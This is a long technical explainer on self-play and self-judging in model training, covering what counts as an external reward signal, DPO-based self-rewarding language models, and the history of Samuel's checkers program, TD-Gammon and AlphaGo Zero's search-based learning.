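# Self-play and self-judging in model training without external reward

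## What self-play and self-judging are, and what counts as an external signal

In self-play, a system trains against or alongside current or earlier copies of itself. In self-judging, a model learns from its own assessments of its outputs. Self-play developed in games. People usually trace it to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, and programs for Go, chess and poker later used it to surpass human experts. Self-judging is mostly used with language models. Researchers use both methods because human examples and ratings cost money, and because those ratings may become less useful once a system outperforms the people rating it.

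Papers on self-play or self-judging often describe their training as having no external reward, no supervision, or "zero data". These phrases cover very different methods. They might apply both to a checkers program that plays itself a million times and to a chatbot that scores its own essays out of five, even though the rules of checkers determine who won each game and the chatbot's score is only another of its outputs.

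### Learning a board game against a copy

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, giving it a number called the reward, and adjusting it to get higher rewards. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose its moves or words. It is usually a neural network, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ chooses action $a$ in situation $s$. A rollout is one complete game or answer sampled from the policy.

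A network can learn noughts and crosses by playing both sides, starting with random moves. Each game runs until one side completes a row or the board fills up. A short piece of code then assigns a reward of +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, or 0 to both for a draw. Training makes the winner's moves slightly more likely in the positions where they occurred, and the loser's moves slightly less likely. The updated network then plays itself again.

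At first the network wins by accident. After enough games it completes a row whenever it can, whichever side it is playing, so leaving a pair unblocked reliably loses. Blocking therefore starts to improve its results, though nobody programmed it. The opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner, an advantage that *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of game-playing methods in other fields, also points out. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general loop: keep a population of policies, train a new one against opponents drawn from it, add the new policy, measure how each policy performs, and adjust how opponents are drawn. In the noughts and crosses example, the population is just the latest copy of the network.

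Nobody showed this network any good moves, but somebody wrote the code that lists the legal moves and recognises three in a row. If only that code is changed, so that three in a row *loses*, the same loop trains a player that avoids rows. The network's starting weights are identical in both cases, so the difference between the players must come from the rules. A game's rules are therefore an external signal, meaning information about success that does not come from the model in training. Human labels, the output of a program that a computer actually runs, and another model's verdict are also external in this sense.

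The rules also provide a lot of external signal for their size, since a few lines of code can decide the result of any number of games. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) groups game engines with compilers and proof checkers, and argues that such checkers stay equally reliable as the model's outputs get harder. Human markers may become less reliable on harder outputs.

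*Beyond Games* found no accepted definition of "self-play", and found that some authors use the term for single-player problems in which no copy of the model plays against another. Some of those systems reward a policy for beating its own earlier score, which the review prefers to call self-competition. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) deliberately broaden the term to cover any training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents, including proposer and solver training, where one copy writes problems and another answers them. Whether a proposer counts as an opponent depends on how it earns its reward.

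### A language model that marks its own answers

For a language model, the situation is a prompt $x$ and the action is a whole answer $y$, so the policy gives a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. If the prompt asks for an essay, no piece of code can determine which answer is better. The simplest self-judging loop therefore samples two answers to the same prompt, asks the same model which is better, and trains the model to favour its choice.

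That comparison produces a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with one marked better than the other. It is usually written $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each answer from 0 to 5 three times, averaging the scores to reduce noise. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became the pair, unless their scores were tied.

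Something then has to convert pairs into changes of the network. Yuan and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, had designed for preferences from human labellers. Write $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and its probability under a fixed reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training adjusts $\pi_\theta$ to make this loss small:

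$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reference policy is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this round of training. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference.

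For each answer, the loss uses the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the reference. The loss falls when that ratio has grown more for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket comes to about 0.139 with $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, and the loss drops to about 0.626. Pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round get the largest updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a model's output degenerate.

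Two features of the formula matter for self-judging. First, the loss depends only on the *gap* between the two ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, provided the rejected one falls faster. Second, no term depends on whether the mark was right, so swapping $y_w$ and $y_l$ throughout would train the model just as smoothly towards the worse answers.

The reference policy comes from an older idea, the KL penalty. (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) In ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward $r$, the policy maximizes

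$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained one moves away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying this cost. A learned reward is only accurate on text like the text it learned from, and without the penalty the policy tends to pile all its probability onto a single high-scoring answer.

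DPO gets the same effect without a separate reward. The best policy for the penalized objective multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Solving this relation for the reward gives any policy an implied reward of $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. The DPO loss then follows from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring $y_w$ is $\sigma$ of the difference in rewards.

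The KL argument applies only partly to self-judging. Staying near the reference model means the judge scores familiar kinds of text, but that doesn't help if the judge is wrong about them.

### Four questions to put to any scheme

The name of a scheme rarely shows where outside information enters it. A reader can usually find out by asking who sets the task, who the opponent is, who decides the result, and who decides what goes into training.

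The table below applies them to checkers, the essay-grading model, and two other schemes. In the first, majority voting, a model answers the same mathematics problem many times. The majority-vote reward is 1 for each rollout whose final answer matches the most common one, and 0 for the rest. In the second, from *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes short programs, then tries to work out a missing piece, such as the output. A Python interpreter (the software that runs the programs) supplies the correct result.

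| Scheme | Who sets the task? | Who is the opponent? | Who decides the result? | Who decides what enters training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers against oneself | The rules and the starting position | A copy of the player | The rules | Nobody; every finished game goes in |
| A model grading its own essays | A separate, fixed model, imitating prompts that people wrote | Nobody; the model's answers compete with one another | The model | The model's scores; the best and worst answers go in, ties stay out |
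| Majority voting on mathematics | The people who wrote the problems | Nobody | The most common answer among the model's own | The people who assembled the problem set |
| Self-written programs run by an interpreter | The model, as proposer | Arguably the proposer, which earns more when the solver often fails, and nothing if it always does | The interpreter | The interpreter; programs that crash stay out |

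What enters training is the easiest of the four to overlook. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) use the term "data gate" for a filter that decides which self-written problems enter training. They trained a model to predict the output of programs it had written itself, and rewarded each answer for agreeing with the model's other answers. The interpreter was not used to compute any reward, but in one run it served as the data gate, admitting only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. Accuracy in that run rose from about 0.14 before training to 0.67. In another run with the same rewards but no gate, accuracy ended at 0.007.

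You could accurately describe both runs as having no external reward, but the successful one still received external information through the gate. The failed one is an example of collapse, which means that true performance falls while the training reward stays high or rises, or that the outputs lose useful variety.

A gate helps only if it brings in something the model lacks. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) compares a gate that accepts code if it compiles with gates that use the model's own scores. Its analysis assumes that a model, trained on code it has approved, ends up approving whatever it writes. Under that assumption the model's own gate stops changing the training data, and the update becomes identical to training with no gate. (Confusingly, the paper classes the compiler check as a "human gate", though no human looks at the code.)

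### What "no external reward" can mean

The weakest meaning of "without external reward" is *no human labels*. Self-play in checkers meets this definition, and so does training on self-written programs, even though both have a reliable external check. "Zero data" in the subtitle of *Absolute Zero* has this meaning, and Zhao et al. state that an interpreter both validates the problems and checks the answers. He et al. likewise define "unsupervised" rewards as ones that need no human effort, which covers both majority votes and proof checkers. They then divide these rewards into intrinsic ones, which come from the model's own confidence or agreement, and external ones. The essay-grading model fits this meaning less clearly. Its training loop used no human scores, but Yuan et al. had first trained it on 3,200 human-written examples and on 1,630 grading examples, which they kept only where the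 scores agreed with human rankings.

A stricter meaning is *no verifier*, where a verifier is a procedure that checks an answer, such as a program interpreter or a proof checker. Majority voting and essay grading meet this definition, but checkers and self-written programs don't. The word "verifiable" doesn't reliably indicate a verifier, because papers use it differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, reserves "verifiable rewards" for scores from task-specific checkers, program runs or outside tools. *CPMobius* (2026) allows a verifiable reward to come from a majority vote, although a vote doesn't check the answer. Chen and colleagues make a more useful distinction, using "verifier" only for evaluators with some guarantee of soundness and calling the rest judges.

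The line between intrinsic and external methods is disputed. He et al. classify self-verification, in which a model checks its own solutions, as external because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. That may well be true, and it can be measured with the generation-verification gap, which is how much a model's answers improve when its own judgments are used to select among them. But if the model being trained gives the verdict, the scheme is self-judging, however good the verdicts are.

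The strictest meaning is *no information from outside the model*, and none of the four rows in the table meets it. Majority voting comes fairly close, but people wrote the problems. Pu and colleagues' ungated run came closer still, and it collapsed. Even in that run, the starting weights contained what the model had learned from human text. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models write 1,000 prompts each without examples. The collections differed markedly, which the researchers attributed to differences in pretraining. When the models were given human-written examples, their prompts became more like those examples and, in most cases, more varied.

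Even if no new information comes in after training starts, the loop can still sharpen the model by moving probability towards answers that were already most likely. This helps when those answers are mostly right. One way to look for sharpening is to measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Sharpening can raise pass@1 while pass@k at large $k$ stays the same or falls.

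"Self" doesn't always mean that a model improves without outside information. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses the word even when the training loop includes teachers, verifiers and reward models, as long as it runs without people. That definition is sensible for budgeting for annotators, but it doesn't help identify where an improvement came from.

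External signals also differ in how much they can establish. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that many checks available in practice can reject a visible failure but can't certify a success. For example, a program that crashes is certainly wrong, but one that finishes running may be wrong too. In the game of checkers, by contrast, the rules determine whether the result is a win, a loss or a draw.

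## Fixing what counts as success: lessons from checkers and backgammon

The noughts and crosses network described earlier gets its reward from the rules of the game, and training makes the winner's moves more likely. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could also identify the winner, but it learned mostly from its own scores for positions in the middle of a game. About thirty years later, Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned in a similar way but also used the actual result of every game. Comparing the two programs shows what a self-taught system gains from an outside definition of success, and what it still lacks once it has one.

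Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn, in 8 to 10 hours of playing time, to play better checkers than the person who had programmed it. He gave the program the rules, a list of features that might matter, and what he called a sense of direction. The last slightly discounted scores further ahead, so that a program with a won game would head for the nearest win instead of moving aimlessly among winning positions. Several of his early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked it. The program had to learn how much each feature mattered and whether it helped or hurt.

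### Samuel's score and the look-ahead

Nobody could compute every line of play to the end of a checkers game, so the program needed a way to judge unfinished positions. Samuel used a weighted sum, which he called the scoring polynomial:

$$S(b) = P(b) + \sum_{i=1}^{16} c_i\, f_i(b)$$

Here $b$ is a board position and $P$ is the piece advantage, with kings and ordinary pieces valued in a ratio of three to two. Each $f_i$ compares the two sides on some other feature, such as mobility, and the coefficient $c_i$ sets how much that feature counts. The program used 16 of these features at a time and kept another 22 in reserve. It could change the coefficients and swap features in and out, but it couldn't change the $P$ term.

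To choose a move, the program looked ahead through the legal moves and replies, normally at least three moves deep and further if a capture was pending. It scored the positions at the end of each line of play and worked backwards, assuming it would pick the highest score on its turns and the opponent would pick the lowest. Suppose move A lets the opponent choose between positions worth +7 and −4, while move B leaves a choice between +3 and +2. Move A is then worth −4 and move B +2, so the program plays B. The +2 is the *backed-up* score of the current position.

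A backed-up score is usually more reliable than a score computed from the current board, because the look-ahead has already played out the next few captures. Samuel's learning method depended on this difference.

### Delta, Alpha and Beta

After each move, the program saved the score of the position. On its next turn, it computed the backed-up score of the new position and subtracted the saved score. Samuel called the difference *delta*. If the program had scored a position at +4 and look-ahead gave −2 a turn later, delta was −6. The earlier score had probably been too high, so the features that had raised it needed less weight and those that had lowered it needed more.

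The program applied this correction indirectly, by keeping a running correlation for each feature between the sign of the feature's contribution and the sign of delta. A new feature's correlation started at zero, and its first agreement with delta raised it by only 1/16, so one lucky move couldn't make the feature dominant. The feature with the highest correlation got the maximum coefficient, and the others got smaller ones in powers of two. For example, a feature with three times another's correlation got eight times its coefficient. If a correlation turned negative, the program reversed the feature's sign. It counted a delta double when the piece balance had changed, and four times when the delta was large enough to mean an almost certain win or loss.

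For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players: Alpha, which adjusted its coefficients after every move, and Beta, which kept the same coefficients for the whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta received a copy of Alpha's scoring system. If Beta won or was ahead, Alpha got a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's largest coefficient to zero. Samuel thought of learning as a climb through a landscape with many minor peaks, and this drastic step was meant to move Alpha off one of them.

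Game results therefore affected only which scoring system Beta used and when Alpha's was drastically changed. In Samuel's first series of tests, an average game produced about 20 changes to the scoring polynomial but only one judgment about who had won.

### Two series of 28 games

Alpha began the first series with 16 arbitrarily chosen features, all weighted equally. It won 16 games and lost 12:

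| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Changes of leading feature | Samuel's account of the play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | at least 14 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | at least 8 | steadily better, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | 8 | fairly good amateurs found it tricky but beatable |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | at least 4 | approaching better than average |

The learning worked, but it was erratic. At least 20 different features had the largest coefficient at some point, and two of them later had it again with the opposite sign, so a feature that had counted most in favor of a position now counted most against it, or vice versa.

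The last row of the table also shows that wins are a poor measure of strength. Alpha lost five of its last seven games, yet people thought most highly of its play during that period. Beta had been collecting Alpha's improvements all along, so it had become harder to beat too. Samuel expected Alpha to win less often as it learned.

He then made four main changes. He had the program learn less from positive deltas, because an opponent's blunder had often raised its backed-up score and made its earlier judgment look too pessimistic. He introduced a new feature every 32 moves instead of every eight. He let delta build up over several moves before the program acted on it, because credit had been going to the positions just before a spectacular capture instead of the quiet moves that prepared it. And he had Beta copy Alpha only after Alpha won a majority of games, since one win could be luck.

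In the first 28 games of the second series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, and the coefficients were much more stable. The improvement in the win count is hard to interpret because Beta now copied Alpha less often by design, and a programming error stopped it copying at all for part of the tests, so Alpha may have been beating an older version of itself. Samuel warned that the two sets of figures weren't strictly comparable. The program also had some odd gaps. After 28 games it still couldn't win an endgame with two kings against one king in a double corner.

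### When the score is its own examiner

Samuel saw a logical difficulty in this. Alpha needed a reliable measure of its performance, but the only one available was the scoring polynomial that the process was supposed to improve.

A scoring function that gives every position a zero would be perfect by the program's own standard but useless for choosing a move. The saved and backed-up scores would always be zero, so delta would be zero too, and the program would have nothing to correct. Samuel mentioned in a footnote that the program might similarly keep only features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board.

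He relied on two remedies. One was the look-ahead. The further ahead the program searches, the less it matters whether the scoring function is any good, and a program that could search to the end of every game wouldn't need one. A crude score can therefore still detect a change in fortunes over a fairly long run of moves. In the terms used earlier, the look-ahead brings in an external signal, because the rules determine which captures are possible. (Using a search as the teacher became far more powerful in AlphaGo Zero, decades later.)

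Samuel's other remedy was a fixed piece-advantage term, which counted having more pieces than the opponent as good. With that term in place, a capture always changes $P$, which would not happen if $P$ only counted the squares.

If a programmer reverses the sign of $P$, the program plays give-away checkers, in which the aim is to get rid of one's pieces. It searches for positions where it has fewer pieces, and delta rewards whichever other features predict losing them. Samuel observed that with learning it could only become better at the give-away game. The legal moves are the same in both games, so the sign, which is set by hand, decides which game the program gets good at, and no amount of practice would reveal that the sign was wrong. Samuel accepted this and counted the sign among the instructions that define the machine's task.

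The fixed term prevented the square-counting problem, as Samuel wrote, but it is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The learned features also affect the score, and in principle some combination of them could offset the piece count, leaving scores that are consistent with each other but of little use for predicting who will win. The delta rule would not correct this, because it rewards agreement between earlier and later scores, which can improve while play gets worse. The black marks were the main protection because they depended on results, but they showed only that something was wrong, so zeroing the largest coefficient was a guess at the cause.

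Samuel (1967), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, wrote that the program had learned quickly with this method but soon reached a plateau, which he blamed on the limits of the man-made list of features. He also thought it notable that the program had improved at all without any absolute standard. His later versions, with better search and a different way of combining features, still couldn't outplay masters. In a 1965 match, the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games played by mail and drew one hurried game across the board.

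### TD-Gammon puts the result into the update

Sutton (1988) called Samuel's program the earliest and best-known use of a *temporal-difference* method, which learns from the difference between successive predictions. Tesauro used Sutton's own version, TD(λ), as his learning rule.

Backgammon is a race between two players who roll dice and move their pieces in opposite directions round a board of 24 points. A player can hit a lone opposing piece on a point, called a blot, and send it back to the start, and can block a point by keeping two or more pieces on it. The first player to take every piece off the board wins, and wins double (a "gammon") if the opponent hasn't taken any off.

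TD-Gammon is a neural network that takes in a position and estimates the chances of each outcome. To choose a move it considers every legal way to play the roll, usually about 20, and picks the one that leads to the position it rates best for the side on move. During training it makes the moves for both sides. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the update after each move as

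$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t} \lambda^{\,t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

The network's weights are $w$, and $Y_t$ is its prediction at move $t$. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ gives the direction to change the weights to raise the prediction at move $k$. The learning rate $\alpha$ is a small positive number, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the correction applies to earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result $z$ replaces the next prediction, so the last difference is $z - Y_f$, where $Y_f$ is the final prediction.

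A single step is easiest to follow if the program keeps a separate number for each position, so that each gradient only affects that position's own number. Take $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.7$, and suppose that the estimate of White's chance of winning goes from 0.50 to 0.60 after a move. The difference is 0.10, so the earlier position's estimate rises by 0.010, to 0.510. The position before that rises by 0.007, and the one before that by 0.0049. Now suppose the last position of the game stands at 0.80. If White wins, $z$ is 1 and the estimate rises by 0.02. If White loses, $z$ is 0 and it falls by 0.08. (In the real network, a change in the weights also moves the estimates of similar positions, which is how it can judge positions it has never met.)

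Most of these steps look like Samuel's, with one prediction correcting an earlier one from the same network. But training won't let the network keep giving every position the same number. If it always predicts 0.5, the differences are zero until the game ends, when the last difference is +0.5 or −0.5. That correction changes the estimates for final positions. In later games, those estimates correct the estimates for the positions before them, and so on back towards the opening. TD-Gammon therefore didn't need a programmer to specify that pieces, or anything else, were valuable.

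### From random play to near the top

At the start of training the weights were random, so both sides played at random. Games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. The networks learned the basics within a few thousand games, even though Tesauro admitted that this looked like an unlikely way to learn anything. They learned to hit the opponent, avoid leaving blots and build new points, and more sophisticated ideas appeared after several tens of thousands of games.

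The best network given only the raw board had 40 hidden units (the internal nodes between a network's input and its output) and trained for 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program by Tesauro that had learned from recorded expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Applications and Case Studies* gives 300,000 training games for this first version and does not explain the difference.

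The later versions also received Neurogammon's hand-designed features, such as the strength of a blockade, and from version 2.0 they looked a move further ahead during play. Sutton and Barto collected their results against strong human players:

| Version | Training games | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Robertie, Magriel and others | lost 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | various grandmasters | lost 7 points over 38 games |
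| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Robertie | lost 1 point over 40 games |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | Kazaros | won 6 points over 20 games |

Dice affect the outcome so much that these scores, from only twenty or forty games, couldn't show on their own whether the program was slightly better or slightly worse than the experts. But Bill Robertie, a former world champion, judged version 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Experts also changed how they played. For some thirty years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon chose a less risky move, and after a few top players tried it in tournaments and did well, slotting virtually disappeared. Training a program to imitate experts would be unlikely to produce this improvement, because the experts were choosing the wrong move.

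The near-master results came from versions with human-designed features and a search, so they can't show what self-play does alone. The raw-board network is the better test, and it reached what Tesauro called a strong intermediate level. Even so, people had made some useful choices about its inputs. As Sutton and Barto note, one input for each point switched on when a single piece stood there, and another switched on for two or more pieces. Those inputs correspond to a blot and a safe point, two of the first things a beginner learns. The network had to learn whether each was good or bad, but the distinction between them was built into its inputs.

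### Predicting the result and choosing a move are different skills

Even when training uses real results, it doesn't measure exactly what the user wants. TD(λ) trains a network to predict outcomes, while a backgammon player needs to choose good moves. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) gives an example in which move A really wins with probability 0.846 and move B with 0.840. A network that estimates these probabilities as 0.842 and 0.843 is very accurate but chooses B, the wrong move. Another network's estimates of 0.719 and 0.621 are far off, yet it correctly chooses A. Reducing the prediction error could therefore, in principle, make the play worse.

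TD-Gammon chose moves well even though its estimates of positions were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, which ought to be far too much for master-level decisions. Tesauro argued that the candidate moves in any one decision lead to very similar positions, so the network's estimates for them are all off by about the same amount, and the errors cancel when it compares them.

The result $z$ also has a limitation that no learning rule can remove, because it comes from a game between two copies of the same network. If both copies play badly, $z$ correctly records the winner of a bad game. Tesauro warned in 1992 that a system learning to predict and act at the same time might get stuck in a state that was self-consistent but far from optimal. An external result rules out scores unrelated to winning, but the network can still develop a narrow style of play that works only against itself.

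### What the dice may have done

Tesauro thought that backgammon's dice gave the learner considerable protection against this in three ways. They push the games into varied positions, so the network can't keep replaying one small part of the game. In a game without chance, he wrote, a self-taught system might develop a horrible strategy that gives consistent results over the few positions it visits, and he cited checkers and Go as games where researchers had found such pathologies. The dice also help games to finish. Pieces in backgammon only move backwards when hit, so even random players eventually reach a result, whereas random players in some other games might cycle through the same positions and never produce a $z$ to learn from. Finally, chance makes the function the network has to learn smoother. A small change in a backgammon position usually makes a small change in the probability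 of winning, while a small change in a chess position can turn a win into a loss.

Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair suspected that the program's success came mostly from the game and the self-play setup, and little from temporal-difference learning. To test this, they replaced temporal-difference learning with one of the simplest learning methods available.

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, started with a network of 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all set to zero. They made a challenger by adding small random changes to the current champion's weights. The two played a few games in pairs, with the same dice rolls and the sides swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, they moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way towards the challenger's, because the challenger might just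 have been lucky. Later in the run they required five wins out of six, and then seven out of eight.

The method used no gradient and no prediction of the game's result. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good public program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. Pollack and Blair's best player won 45%. Only one of ten further runs produced a competitive player when they raised the standard for challengers on the same timetable. All ten runs did so when they raised it only if challengers were succeeding more than 15% of the time.

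They also tested whether a matched opponent helps learning. In a modified experiment, the champion and the challenger each played a third network, which was either the current champion or a fixed player taken from round 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 of the original run. Learning against the weakest fixed player was fast at first, then slowed. Learning against the strongest started very slowly, because a beginner that loses nearly every game gets hardly any information from another loss. Training against the current champion worked better than training against any of the fixed players, in averages over four runs each. Playing a copy of itself keeps the learner's chance of winning near 50%, where a game's result is most informative.

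When Pollack and Blair made every 5,000th champion play the others, they found worrying cycles. The champion from round 45,000 beat the one from round 70,000, which beat the one from round 85,000, which beat the one from round 45,000. A champion can beat one earlier version of itself and still lose to another. The cycles didn't stop overall progress in this run, since later champions did steadily better against fixed benchmarks. But a string of wins over recent copies isn't a measure of improvement, and researchers later developed ways of choosing opponents with this in mind.

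Pollack and Blair thought that the randomness of the dice was too simple an explanation on its own. Monopoly also has dice, but an early lead tends to grow, whereas in backgammon the lead keeps changing hands. They had their final champion play itself, then replayed positions from those games with 200 different sequences of dice. While the two sides were still in contact, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%, so almost every position offered something to learn from. They also argued that backgammon prevents a kind of collusion seen in chess, where two copies of a learner can settle into endless draws and neither has a reason to change. Backgammon has no draws, and it is difficult to throw a game when the dice may reverse the result.

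### What each side of the dispute established

Pollack and Blair first reported the experiment in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996), where they called Tesauro's learning method "non-essential" to his success. By 1998 they conceded that the method had provided "some advantage", but they still believed that their players had nearly matched Tesauro's 1992 networks. They had to infer this indirectly, because they didn't have those networks and nobody had tested them against PUBEVAL.

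Tesauro still had his 1992 networks, so he tested them against PUBEVAL. *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998) reports that his network with 20 hidden units, the same number as Pollack and Blair's, won 55.7% of 10,000 games. With 40 hidden units, it won 60.2%, and even with 10 it won 50.7%. By his estimate, the gap between 56% and Pollack and Blair's 40–45% corresponded to 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one. If anything, the test understated his network's strength, because the network had learned to value double-stake wins, which the test didn't count.

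The simple method therefore didn't match temporal-difference learning, which removes most of the support for the claim that the learning method wasn't essential.

Tesauro was less certain why the simple method fell short, and he offered a working hypothesis. He thought that mutation and selection had found only a linear solution, in which each feature of the board has a fixed value whatever surrounds it. PUBEVAL consists of two linear functions, so a network capable of nonlinear solutions should have been able to beat it. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, his best player won 41% of its games, and its weights were still so small when it stopped improving that it behaved as a linear function. His own temporal-difference networks had also learned linear ideas in their first few thousand games before going beyond them, so the simple method may have stalled at that early stage.

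Pollack and Blair's positive result still holds. Starting from zero weights and learning only from who won a handful of games, their network came to win two games in five against a program trained on expert judgment. Tesauro agreed that it was surprising the approach worked at all and thought it worth studying in its own right. Pollack and Blair's comparison with fixed opponents is also decent evidence that the matched opponent helped, although there were only four runs per condition and all the fixed opponents came from the same original run.

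Both learners were trained on wins and losses determined by the rules of backgammon. The argument was about how efficiently a method could turn those results into better weights, and temporal-difference learning made much better use of them. Neither experiment tried learning backgammon without the results, so they don't show how well a learner could have done with a self-made score like Samuel's.

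The evidence is weakest on the role of the dice. Tesauro's three effects are plausible, and Pollack and Blair measured how often the lead changes, but neither he nor they trained the same learner on a version of the game without chance. They also disagreed about the evidence from other games. Tesauro expected a self-taught chess or Go program to need added variety, such as random starting positions or moves chosen by probability, and noted that Othello and Go researchers had found such noise important. Pollack and Blair replied in their 1996 paper that people who added randomness to games without chance had generally not had much success.

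## Learning from one's own games by search: AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Tesauro expected a self-taught Go program to need some added randomness, since Go has no dice. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely from self-play. It did add randomness to its moves, but a more important difference from TD-Gammon was how it learned to choose them. TD-Gammon learned to predict results and used those predictions to pick its moves. AlphaGo Zero searched many moves ahead at every turn, then trained its network to immediately favour the moves that the search had found.

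In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture stones by surrounding them. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives about $10^{170}$ legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves per turn. Handwritten scoring functions had worked in chess but failed in Go, where the value of a stone can depend on the whole board. The original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, first learned from 30 million positions in games between human experts, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and random play.

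### Why a search finds better moves

A network's raw policy assigns each move a probability without playing any of them out. It may therefore favour a capture that loses a large group of stones three moves later. A search plays out those three moves on an internal board and reaches a position where the loss is obvious enough for the same network to detect. The network's evaluations of these easier positions can then be used to correct its first choice.

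Like Samuel's look-ahead, the search also adds information from outside the network by applying the rules of the game. This matters most at the start of training, when the network's evaluations are worthless and only finished games are informative. The network can then learn to judge positions near the end of the game first and work back towards the opening, much as TD-Gammon did.

AlphaGo Zero used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The documentation for OpenSpiel's *alpha zero* explains that the standard version estimates a position's value by playing random moves from there to the end of the game, and starts by treating all moves as equally promising. AlphaGo Zero instead used its network's output both to estimate the value and to judge at the start which moves were promising.

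### One cycle of training

The network takes a position $s$ and returns two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The vector $\mathbf{p}$ contains a probability for each move, called its prior. The number $v$ estimates the final result for the player about to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The search then runs a series of simulations from the current position. Each one follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the tree doesn't yet contain. At every position on the way, it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

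$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value found so far after that move, on a scale from 0 to 1, $P$ is the move's prior, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move is visited, so a move must lead to good values to keep being chosen. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives a version in which $c$ starts at 1.25 and rises very slowly with the number of visits.

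When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search uses that estimate to update the average value of each move that led there. If the game has ended, the search uses the actual result instead. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds per move, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology (2024).

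The search's output is $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of visits that went to each move. In training, the program picks its actual move at random in proportion to these shares. It also adds noise to the priors at the start of each search, so the search may still visit moves that the network rates poorly. The program's success doesn't prove that this added variety was necessary.

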